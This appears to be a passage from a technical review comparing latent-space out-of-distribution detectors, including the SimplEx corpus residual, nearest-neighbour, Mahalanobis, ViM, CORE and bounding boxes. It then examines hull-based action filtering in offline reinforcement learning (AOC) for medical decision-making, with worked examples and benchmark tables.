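His reply is to measure the distance to the boundary as well. In the last hidden layer, where the scores are linear, the distance from a representation to the surface on which classes i and j have equal scores is

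|sᵢ − sⱼ| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores and wᵢ and wⱼ are their coefficient vectors. Yousefzadeh finds the nearest boundary point at which no other class scores higher and no hidden unit is negative. Every adversarial image in his test was closer to a boundary than any unaltered training or test image, so a single threshold on this distance caught them all.

He also defines an ambiguity indicator, the distance to the nearest boundary minus the distance to the hull. It is negative when an image is closer to a boundary, where the model's answer changes, than to the hull of the training data.

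| Image | Distance to the hull | Distance to a boundary | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test image, a cat | 0.508 | 2.546 | 2.04 |
| Second test image | 0.845 | 2.494 | 1.65 |
| Its adversarial version | 0.640 | 0.0001 | −0.64 |
| Test image 732, a bird between wires | 2.143 | 0.3745 | −1.77 |
| The same bird with the wires removed | 0.605 | 1.225 | 0.62 |

Test image 732 shows a bird with parallel wires above and below it, an arrangement Yousefzadeh found in none of the training images. When he removed the wires, the image moved much closer to the hull and away from the boundary. The residual alone would have flagged the original as unusual. People in earlier psychological experiments had also found many of the images with strongly negative indicators hard to classify.

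The indicator is less suitable as a warning. It is negative for 21.7% of ordinary test images, but the network classifies more than 90% of the test set correctly, so over half of those warnings would be for correctly classified images. Subtracting the hull distance from the boundary distance also makes adversarial images harder to detect. The boundary distance alone separated them perfectly from ordinary images, but with the indicator, the bird is ranked as more suspicious than the adversarial image in the table.

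The subtraction can also hide an unfamiliar input. An image 3 from the hull and 5 from the nearest boundary would have an indicator of 2, almost the same as the cat's. Separate thresholds for the two distances would flag this image for its residual and the adversarial one for its position near a boundary. They would still miss a dog that the network places firmly among the cats. Yousefzadeh adds that it may be possible to design adversarial images that stay far from the boundaries and some distance from the hull, in which case neither distance would reveal them.

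## Comparison with nearest-neighbour, Gaussian and subspace distances

Most detectors that work on latent representations measure how far an input is from its nearest training examples, from the average of a class, or from the main directions in which the training data vary, rather than from a convex hull. Like the corpus residual, these scores need a threshold set on ordinary inputs, but they take much less computation. A hospital that only wanted warnings would therefore have little reason to use SimplEx unless the residual detected more unfamiliar patients.

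### Three formulas

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the k-th closest training example, c₍ₖ₎:

‖h − c₍ₖ₎‖.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour after rescaling every representation to length 1. It recommends this score because it assumes nothing about how the training data are distributed. With k = 1, the familiar region consists of a ball around each training example. In the same coordinates, the score is never smaller than the corpus residual. The score is also closely related to density, because the k-th neighbour is far away where examples are sparse. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a density estimate of this kind that correlates with the errors of models used to simulate atoms.

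The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and takes the distance to the closest class average:

the smallest value over all classes c of √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)),

where μ_c is the average representation of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the examples around their own class averages. All classes share the same Σ, so the familiar region is a set of ellipsoids with the same shape and orientation. A label-free version uses one average and one covariance for all the data, which gives a single ellipsoid.

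When classes differ in spread, as they often do, a shared covariance fits some of them badly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reduces the problem by rescaling representations to length 1 before fitting. With one large image network, the rescaled score missed 18.4% of a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The third score treats familiar data as nearly flat. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *ViM* (2022), find the D directions in which the training representations extend furthest from a chosen origin, o, and measure what lies outside them:

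s(h) = ‖(h − o) − P(h − o)‖,

where P projects a vector onto those D directions. They call this distance the residual, but it involves no corpus weights, so "subspace distance" is a clearer name here. The familiar region is a slab around a flat surface that extends without limit. ViM itself combines the subspace distance with the network's output scores, l₁ to l_C:

α · s(h) − log(e^(l₁) + … + e^(l_C)).

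The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. An input looks unfamiliar if it lies far from the main directions or if all its output scores are low.

### A case where the scores disagree

Suppose four corpus patients who survived are at (−5, 0), (−4, 1), (−4, −1) and (−3, 0), and four who died are at (5, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 0). The main direction of variation is the horizontal axis. Of three new patients, one is in the gap between the groups, one is just above the second group, and one is far out along the axis.

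| Score | Patient at (0, 0) | Patient at (4, 2) | Patient at (9, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus residual | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Nearest example (k = 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis, by class | 5.7 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Mahalanobis, label-free | 0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Subspace distance (D = 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The corpus residual ranks the patient at (4, 2) as more unusual than the one at (0, 0), while the nearest-neighbour and class-wise Mahalanobis scores reverse this order. The patient at (9, 0) has the highest corpus residual of the three, but his subspace distance is zero because he lies exactly along the main direction. The nearest-neighbour score would miss him too after scaling each representation to unit length, since (9, 0) and (5, 0) both become (1, 0).

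The scores that fail to flag the gap have something in common. The corpus residual, the subspace distance and the label-free Mahalanobis distance are all convex functions, so for any blend of the corpus

f(w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) ≤ w₁f(c₁) + … + wₙf(cₙ) ≤ the largest f(cⱼ).

A convex score cannot rank a patient inside the hull above every corpus patient. The other two scores are not convex because they take the smallest of several distances, so they can rise between the groups.

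The same inequality shows that the hull catches some of what the subspace distance catches. Let m be the largest subspace distance of any corpus patient. Moving from h to its nearest blend changes the subspace distance by at most r(h), and the blend's own subspace distance is at most m, so

r(h) ≥ s(h) − m.

For the patient at (4, 2), this gives a residual of at least 2 − 1 = 1, and the actual residual is exactly 1. Any patient further from the main directions than every point in the corpus therefore has a positive corpus residual, though not necessarily one above the warning threshold.

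*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out that if familiar inputs fill a convex region that unfamiliar inputs never enter, the hull of any sample of familiar inputs lies inside that region. A detector that accepts only inputs inside the hull therefore accepts nothing unfamiliar. But in more than one dimension, the hull of a finite sample may cover almost none of the familiar inputs, as with the CIFAR-10 test images, which all lay outside it.

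One can also combine a hull with a subspace. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that compresses each material's features to five numbers before measuring the distance to a hull. The paper uses density estimates instead, because they allow the familiar region to have separate pieces.

### From ViM to CORE

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested their scores on two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. On the older design, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.841 for the subspace distance alone. The subspace distance reached 0.977 on textures but only 0.768 on photographs of plants and animals, which lay closest to the main directions. On the other network, a transformer, ViM and Mahalanobis distance were almost equal,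 at 0.962 and 0.960.

*MaRS* (2026) measures the leftover vector, the part of a representation outside the main directions, by its Mahalanobis distance instead of its length. In a test on two sets of medical images, the unfamiliar images stood out most in directions where the leftover vectors of familiar images varied little, and plain length gives those directions little influence. SimplEx could weight its own leftover vector, h − ĥ, in the same way, estimating the covariance from the leftover vectors of held-out patients.

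Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split a representation around the coefficient vector w of the predicted class. One part lies along w and determines that class's score. The other part, h_⊥, is at right angles to w:

h_⊥ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

CORE uses the direction of h_⊥, not its length. For each class, it averages h_⊥ over that class's training images and rescales the average to length 1. A new image's membership score is the cosine of the angle between its h_⊥ and the average direction for its predicted class. CORE standardises both this score and a confidence score computed from the network's outputs, then adds them. A low sum suggests the image is unfamiliar.

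h_⊥ has no effect on the predicted class's score but can change the scores of the other classes, so Yang and colleagues' description of it as what the classifier discards holds only for the predicted class. Confidence and membership come from perpendicular parts of the representation, but this doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, as the paper argues, because perpendicular parts can still vary together. The two scores had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases reported. Their sum was still more useful than either score alone, with an average AUROC over five networks of 0.849, compared with 0.806 for confidence and 0.813 for membership.

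Two of the networks classified CIFAR-100 photographs and three classified ImageNet photographs. Yang and colleagues tested each network on eight sets of unfamiliar images and compared CORE with 16 other scores. For ImageNet, they gave every method about 13 training images per class, or 1% of the training set, and repeated the test for some methods with all the training images. The table shows how much the amount of training data affects the results. Its last column combines the full-data ImageNet results with the CIFAR-100 results, which always used the full training set.

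| Score | ImageNet transformer (ViT), 1% of images | Same network, all images | Five-network average, 1% for ImageNet | Five-network average, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis, rescaled to length 1 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| ViM | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.448 | 0.778 | 0.727 | 0.811 |

With 1% of the images, the nearest-neighbour score on this transformer was worse than chance. CORE's average lead over the nearest-neighbour score shrank from 0.122 to 0.042 when both could use the full training set, so the small reference set accounted for much of the original gap. More images did not always help. On another transformer, the nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.714 when the share of images increased from 1% to 10%, then rose to 0.859 with all the images.

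CORE was best on all three ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-100, a sum of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores did better, reaching 0.877 and 0.851 compared with 0.821 and 0.808 for CORE. That sum did much worse on the ImageNet transformers when it had only 1% of the images.

These results suggest that the corpus residual may work poorly with a small corpus. A corpus of 1,000 images, like the one SimplEx used for digits, would contain one image per ImageNet class. Blending several examples may work better than relying on single neighbours when examples are few, since SimplEx's advantage in reconstruction was largest with its corpus of 100 patients. Nobody appears to have tested whether this also holds for detection.

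### Bounding boxes

A box spans the range from the lowest to the highest value of each hidden unit over a group of examples. It contains the group's convex hull, so it accepts every input the hull accepts and usually many more. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, which covers models that predict the properties of chemicals, notes that a single box can't reveal empty regions inside it.

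Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, use many small boxes instead. They divide each class into clusters, about √n of them for n training images, and fit a box to each. One version of their score counts how many values of a new input fall outside the box. The other adds up how far outside they fall:

the smallest value over boxes of Σᵢ max(Lᵢ − φᵢ, 0, φᵢ − Uᵢ),

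where φᵢ is the input's i-th value and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the box's limits. Both use only boxes from the predicted class, though a further variant averages over classes according to the network's probabilities. With one box around each group in the example, the added distances for the three patients are 3, 1 and 4, the same as their distances to the nearest corpus patient.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the method on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image tests, with separate tests for images clearly different from the training classes ("far") and images that resemble them ("near"). Unlike the rival distances, their default version also uses convolutional layers earlier in the network. The first row of the table shows a version that uses only the last hidden layer. Both box rows use the count.

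| Score | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, last hidden layer only | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Boxes, with earlier layers | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis, by class | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.817 | 0.750 |

On the last hidden layer alone, the boxes did about as well as the nearest-neighbour score. Most of the improvement on clearly different images came from adding earlier layers, which suggests that the choice of layers can matter more than the shape fitted to them. The transformer results are more direct evidence for the boxes, because Yahiaoui and colleagues monitored only the last block of the network. On one ImageNet transformer, the count scored 0.820 on similar images, compared with 0.790 for Mahalanobis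 distance, 0.770 for ViM and 0.741 for nearest neighbours. It scored slightly below all three on clearly different images.

A hull around each cluster would fit more tightly than a box but exclude more ordinary inputs, and the box results can't show which effect would be larger.

### When the representation matters more than the score

The best score may depend on the network. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared two detectors that need no class labels. They used 59 pairings of an unmodified pretrained network with a detection task, 51 for images and 8 for text. One detector was the label-free Mahalanobis distance. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the representations and uses it to test whether the data around a new input look typical.

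The image rows in the table show the average AUROC on two sets of photographs that resemble the familiar ones. The text rows cover requests to a digital assistant that fall outside the types it was trained to handle.

| Network | Task | Label-free Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | images | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, base | images | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3, large | images | 0.887 | 0.882 |
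| BERT | text | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | text | 0.903 | 0.900 |

Moving from the small to the large image network raised the AUROC far more than changing the detector did, and it nearly eliminated the difference between detectors. A larger model did not help on a second text task, where Mahalanobis distance reached 0.965 with BERT and 0.951 with the larger Qwen3 model.

If this pattern extends to other scores, the corpus residual would perform about as well as the alternatives on a strong network. But two detectors are limited evidence for this, and Barkley and colleagues call for tests with other kinds. The SimplEx networks were also small and trained for one task each, so they are closer to the conditions in which the choice of detector still mattered.

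Nearest-neighbour, Gaussian and subspace scores can all fail on the same problem. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials, such as stiffness. They trained each network without one kind of material, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, and checked whether the detectors could pick out that kind. Across 264 combinations of task, network and missing material, the average AUROC was 0.512 for the 20th nearest neighbour, 0.513 for a Mahalanobis score and 0.509 for the subspace distance. The best detector, based on the angle to the nearest training example, averaged 0.531.

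Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled ordinary and unfamiliar materials to test whether the representations differed between the two groups at all. The classifiers averaged about 0.54, although they separated the groups almost perfectly in a few combinations. A corpus residual would probably have done poorly in most of the other combinations too. One likely reason for the low scores is that these networks predict quantities, so training does not push their representations into separate classes as it does in an image classifier. The networks in the prostate-cancer and digit tests were classifiers, so their results may not carry over to networks that predict a length of stay or a dose.

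### No benchmark with the corpus residual

No published benchmark appears to compare the corpus residual with nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and subspace scores. The comparisons by Yang and colleagues, Yahiaoui and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all omit it. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier list scores including Mahalanobis distance, ViM and two reconstruction errors, but none based on a hull. Itai and colleagues tested a hull method against common anomaly detectors, but their method used volume instead of distance.

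Non-negative kernel regression is the most closely related method with a direct comparison. As *DeepNNK* (2020) describes, it approximates an input by a sum of its neighbours with non-negative weights, and the chosen neighbours form a convex polytope around the input. It measures similarity with a kernel function, so its error can differ greatly from the distance to a hull. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (2024) applies the method to text, with AUROC values between 0.79 and 0.98 on three datasets when the language model had been fine-tuned. With BERT left unchanged, Barkley and colleagues list a variant at 0.672 on the assistant requests, well below the 0.791 of label-free Mahalanobis distance. This is weak evidence against the corpus residual, because non-negative kernel regression differs from it in more than the kernel.

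The SimplEx experiments do not show whether the residual would beat a standard nearest-neighbour score, because their baselines all measured the distance to an average of neighbours, which can be very different from the distance to a single neighbour. For the patient at (0, 0), the two nearest corpus patients are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so a baseline of this kind gives him a score of zero, even though each of them is 3 away. The baselines therefore miss the same gaps between corpus patients as the hull distance does.

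It is also untested whether the non-negative weights improve detection over a subspace distance, which ignores how far an input lies along the main directions. They can help, as with the patient at (9, 0), but a benchmark would have to measure how often unfamiliar inputs lie far out along those directions, as his does, and how often they fall in gaps between training representations.

Some evidence suggests that networks tend to misclassify inputs with a large nearest-neighbour distance. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, estimated a classifier's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers. They computed each input's average distance to its 25 nearest training examples and set a threshold that 99% of ordinary inputs fell below. They counted every input beyond the threshold as misclassified and used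 confidence to judge the rest. Over 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 networks per task, the error of the accuracy estimate was typically 27% lower than with the best existing method.

In one of their examples, tissue slides from a new source filled a region of the latent space that held almost no familiar slides, and the network misclassified a very high proportion of the new slides. A similar study of the corpus residual could use the British patients in the transatlantic test, whose outcomes are known.

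### Cost and explanation

The table compares the approximate computation each score needs for one new patient, assuming a corpus of 1,000 examples, 50 numbers per representation, two classes and 25 main directions. It excludes the one-off computation needed to fit each score.

| Score | Multiplications per patient | What a doctor could see |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus residual, SimplEx search | 100,000 per step, often for thousands of steps | a weighted list of patients |
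| Corpus residual, Wolfe's method | at most about 310,000 per step, usually with far fewer steps | a weighted list of patients |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 50,000 | the k closest patients, without weights |
| Mahalanobis, by class | about 2,600 | the closest class |
| Subspace distance | about 1,300 | no patients |
| CORE | about 200 | no patients |

For a hospital with a few hundred new patients a day, even the slowest of these methods is fast enough. Computation becomes a problem with large reference sets. Storing all 1.28 million ImageNet training images as 2,048 numbers each takes about 10 gigabytes, and a plain Frank–Wolfe step would have to read all of it. CORE needs about 8 megabytes for the same network.

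Like the hull distance, a nearest-neighbour score requires storing the training examples, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* notes that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of them. Each Frank–Wolfe step also searches for one example, so similar methods might speed it up.

The extra computation is useful mainly for the explanation it provides. A list of nearest neighbours also shows the doctor real patients, but their average score is not guaranteed to be close to the new patient's. With the corpus weights, the output bound limits how far the weighted average score can be from the new patient's, and the residual shows how tight that limit is. The residual is therefore useful even if another score is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

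A program could therefore use SimplEx for explanations and a nearest-neighbour or class-wise Mahalanobis score for warnings. The patient at (0, 0) would then trigger a warning even though his residual is zero.

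## Using the residual to restrict decisions learned from past data

If the residual only triggers a warning, a doctor still makes the decision. A program that chooses treatments itself could use the residual to rule some of them out. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) built and tested such a program, the Accountable Offline Controller (AOC). One of the colleagues, van der Schaar, also worked on SimplEx.

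### Why untried actions look good

Offline control, or offline reinforcement learning, means learning how to act from records of past decisions without trying anything new. Each record contains the situation, the action someone took and a reward, which is a number for how well things went. The program estimates each action's value, meaning the total reward it expects to follow, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

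Choosing the action with the highest estimated value goes wrong when the records don't cover some actions well. Suppose that ten doses of a drug are equally good, with a true value of 5. The estimates for seven common doses are almost exact, but those for three rare doses are each too high or too low by 2, independently and with equal probability. The program will choose a rare dose unless all three of those estimates are too low, which happens one time in eight. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls such errors extrapolation error. They can spread, because many methods calculate an action's value partly from the estimated value of the next action.

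*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that the recorded actions in four sets of simulated robot data averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest estimated values averaged 95% to 99%. The paper attributes this to ReLU networks, whose estimates tend to continue in a straight line outside the convex hull of the recorded actions. If the estimate is rising at the edge of the hull, the most extreme action gets the highest estimate.

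Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, found that value estimates in simple one-dimensional tasks were usually accurate inside or near the hull of the recorded situations and actions. However, their theoretical bound on how much a value can change depends on the distance to the nearest record. The hull matters to this bound only because no point inside it can be further from a record than the hull's diameter. The theory therefore supports restricting actions by their distance to the nearest record, but gives no specific reason to use the hull.

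The usual remedy is pessimism, which *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes as favoring the conservative choice when a decision's value is uncertain. AOC does this by refusing actions that are poorly supported by past cases.

### How the controller chooses an action

AOC first trains a network to predict the value of each recorded action from the current measurements, the action and the preceding history. The network's final step is linear, as in SimplEx, so value is a linear function of the latent representation. For each new decision, AOC then does the following:

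1. It draws candidate actions at random, typically 100, and computes a representation for each.
2. For each candidate, it finds a small set of past cases whose representations closely surround the candidate's.
3. It computes the candidate's corpus residual, using this small set as the corpus.
4. It discards the candidates with the largest residuals.
5. It estimates the value of each remaining candidate as the weighted average of the values of its past cases, and chooses the highest.

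In the simpler tasks, the value of a past case is the total reward that followed it, with later rewards counting for less. So a high estimate means that things went well after similar actions in similar situations, and a doctor could look up those cases.

The set in step 2 comes from what Sun and colleagues call the minimal hull, which is the smallest-volume hull that contains the candidate and is formed by at most d + 1 cases, where d is the length of the representation. Suppose a fourth case, D, at (1, 1), joins A, B and C from the earlier triangle. The point (1.3, 1.0) lies in both ABC, which has an area of 6, and BCD, which has an area of 2.5, so its minimal hull is BCD. The cases in a minimal hull are affinely independent, so the weights are unique.

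Finding the minimal hull exactly takes too long with many records, so AOC searches only among the 2(d + 1) nearest cases. With four numbers per representation (d = 4), there are 252 ways to choose five cases out of ten. With 50 numbers, there would be about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 51 out of 102, so using AOC with the SimplEx networks would require a further shortcut.

The weights must also be non-negative. This condition is part of the definition of the hull, but Sun and colleagues omit it from their formula for step 3. Without it, step 3 would measure the distance to the affine hull, which is zero for every candidate when there are d + 1 affinely independent cases, so the filter would be useless.

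The output bound limits how far the network's value for a candidate can be from its value for the blend. Because AOC averages recorded values vⱼ instead of the network's values for the same cases, the full limit has a second term:

|w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ − l(h)| ≤ ‖l‖ · r(h) + w₁|v₁ − l(c₁)| + … + wₙ|vₙ − l(cₙ)|.

The second term is the network's average error on the past cases, so a small residual guarantees little if the network fits those cases badly. The limit also does not bound how far l(h) is from the true value.

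### Varying only the filter

The main test uses a simulated pendulum that the controller has to swing upright and balance. In half of the recorded data, the motor turns the pendulum the opposite way. The controller's input doesn't include the motor's direction, so the controller has to infer it from the recent history.

Here AOC keeps a fixed share of the candidates, those with the smallest residuals, instead of using a fixed threshold. Sun and colleagues varied this share on the pendulum and in a maze, where an agent has to pass through one of two gates to reach a goal. Higher scores are better in both.

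| Share of candidates kept | Pendulum | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | not tested | 6.97 |
| 30% | −2.05 | 2.58 |
| 50% | −1.25 | −3.10 |
| 70% | not tested | −3.20 |
| 90% | −503 | not tested |
| 100% | −853 | not tested |

Without the filter, AOC did much worse on the pendulum than the average recorded run, which scored −246. When the filter removed half of the candidates, AOC scored close to zero, the best possible score. Removing only the worst 10% helped a little, but the results varied widely between runs.

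The pendulum test is stronger evidence than the ranking tests with British patients and handwritten letters, which did not link large residuals to errors. The network, the data and the way of drawing candidates stayed the same, and the result changed with the filter. The actions with large residuals must therefore have included many whose values AOC badly overestimated.

The improvement might instead come from having fewer actions to choose from, and therefore fewer overestimated ones. This is unlikely to explain much of it, because a random half of 100 candidates would still contain at least one of the five with the highest estimates about 97% of the time. Sun and colleagues attribute the slightly lower score at 30% to having fewer actions to choose from.

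Another possible explanation is that staying close to the records is enough by itself. Li, Misra and colleagues found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods often learn good behaviour even when the rewards are all zero or reversed. But closeness alone probably doesn't explain the pendulum result, since a network that only imitated the recorded actions scored −225.

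The experiment doesn't show that the hull is the best way to measure support. A filter based on the distance to the nearest case might have worked as well, and Sun and colleagues don't report a clear test of one. They varied the number of neighbours from which AOC builds its hull, and the score was −671 with one neighbour, −510 with 10, −1.25 with 20 and −2.06 with 100. But the result for one neighbour, including its spread, is identical to that of a separate nearest-neighbour controller, so it may not come from AOC with its filter.

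### A filter that always keeps something

Keeping 50% of the candidates was best on the pendulum but failed in the maze, where the best share was 10%. The recorded agents probably moved in nearly the same direction at any one place, so only a few of the possible moves had good support in the data. A user would have to find the right share for each task, which is difficult in a hospital because testing different shares means treating patients differently.

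The right share can also change from one decision to the next. Suppose that four possible doses have residuals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one patient, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 for another. Keeping half of them discards two well-supported doses for the first patient and keeps two poorly supported ones for the second. If residuals rarely exceed 1 in ordinary decisions, the program could instead use 1 as an absolute threshold. It would then keep all four doses for the first patient and none for the second, whose treatment it would leave to a doctor. The formal definition of AOC has an absolute threshold, but the experiments used the relative one.

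DOGE, a method by Li and colleagues, sets its limit from the recorded data. It trains a second network to estimate how far an action is from the recorded ones, and requires the chosen actions' average distance to stay below the average for the records. This limit doesn't depend on which candidates are available, but it applies to the average during training, so a single decision can still exceed it.

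### Comparison with other controllers

The table compares AOC with several other controllers on the pendulum and two harder simulations, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. The pendulum data contain 300,000 recorded steps, and the other two datasets contain a million each.

| Controller | Pendulum | Lander | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC, random candidates | −1.25 | 254 | −90 |
| AOC, candidates from an imitation network | not tested | not tested | 277 |
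| Nearest recorded case | −690 | −64 | −112 |
| Several nearest cases | −671 | −31 | −110 |
| Imitation network | −225 | 54 | 209 |
| TD3, a standard value-learning method | −12 | 255 | 19 |
| Planning with a learned simulator | −1.34 | −96 | −97 |
| Average recorded run | −246 | 185 | 202 |

AOC did far better than the nearest-neighbour controllers, the only others whose decisions can be traced to past cases, and about as well as the best black-box method on the pendulum and the lander. We can't attribute its advantage over the nearest-neighbour controllers to the hull alone, because they lack AOC's filter.

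The black-box comparison is also weaker than it looks, because TD3 was designed for learning by trial and error and has no protection against extrapolation error. Sun and colleagues didn't compare against conservative Q-learning, a well-known offline method that lowers the estimated values of unsupported actions.

AOC failed on the walker when it drew its candidates at random. Each action has four numbers, so 100 candidates cover only about three values for each number. Taking candidates from the imitation network solved the problem and scored higher than imitation alone, but the difference was smaller than the variation in either method's results. Sun and colleagues name high-dimensional control as a limitation, but argue that medical treatments usually involve few choices.

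### Hospital patients

The only test on real patient data used records of more than 6,000 people on a general ward at a Californian medical centre. The decision was whether to use an oxygen therapy device. The records contained no rewards, so Sun and colleagues adapted AOC to imitate the clinicians. The adapted version represents only the patient's measurements and history, and blends the actions that clinicians took in similar cases.

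On held-out records, this version matched the clinicians' decisions about as often as a black-box imitation network and more often than a nearest-neighbour method. But agreement with clinicians doesn't show that patients would do better, and this version never uses the residual to discard an action. The test therefore supports using past cases to explain decisions, but not using the residual to restrict them.

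It did suggest another warning, for patients whose minimal hull contains cases that received different treatments. Such a patient is near the boundary between the treatments and may need a doctor's attention. The patient's nearest neighbours can all have had the same treatment, so checking only them would miss this. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with plots of a few patients, but don't report whether the program made more mistakes on the patients this warning would flag.

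### Detecting a disturbance

Sun and colleagues also used the residual to detect trouble while a black-box controller operated the walker. After 500 steps, they began adding random noise to the controller's actions. Averaged over ten runs, the residual stayed close to zero during steady walking and rose clearly once the noise began, while the reward fell suddenly. They suggest flagging values more than three standard deviations from the steady level.

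The disturbance was easy to detect because the noise changed the actions, which the representation depends on. A warning would be more useful if it came before the reward fell, but here it came at about the same time. Sun and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and they treat the first 100 steps, when the walker is starting to move, separately from steady walking. Their code page lists scripts for repeating the pendulum, maze and ward experiments, but not this one.

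### Later methods

Later work has kept the idea of the hull but avoided computing it. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, define a safe region as the hull of the recorded situations and actions plus a margin around it. They consider finding this region exactly "impractical and unnecessary". Their program instead adds a little noise to recorded actions and pulls the estimated value of each altered action towards that of the original. Its average score on 12 sets of simulated robot data was 70.7, against 58.2 for TD3+BC, an earlier offline method. Since the program never measures a distance to the hull, this improvement is little evidence for or against using the residual.

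Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*, use a more local region, the hull of the actions taken in the most similar recorded situations, again with a margin. They point out that an action can be close to this hull but far from any recorded action. Their program also replaces the hull with noise at two strengths.

Medical researchers still regard unsupported treatments as a serious problem. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) warns that going beyond clinical expertise can produce harmful recommendations. Some recent methods restrict the choice of treatments before estimating any values. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) considers only the treatments that clinicians most often chose for patients in a similar state.

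*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) draws several candidate treatments from a model of clinicians' decisions every four hours and selects the one with the highest estimated value. This resembles AOC with an imitation network, but without the filter. As the paper acknowledges, the records may not cover the chosen treatment. If the model gives a poorly supported treatment a probability of 5%, that treatment has a 64% chance of appearing among 20 candidates, and could then be selected because its estimated value is too high. An absolute threshold on the residual could remove it before selection, but no published study appears to have tried this combination.
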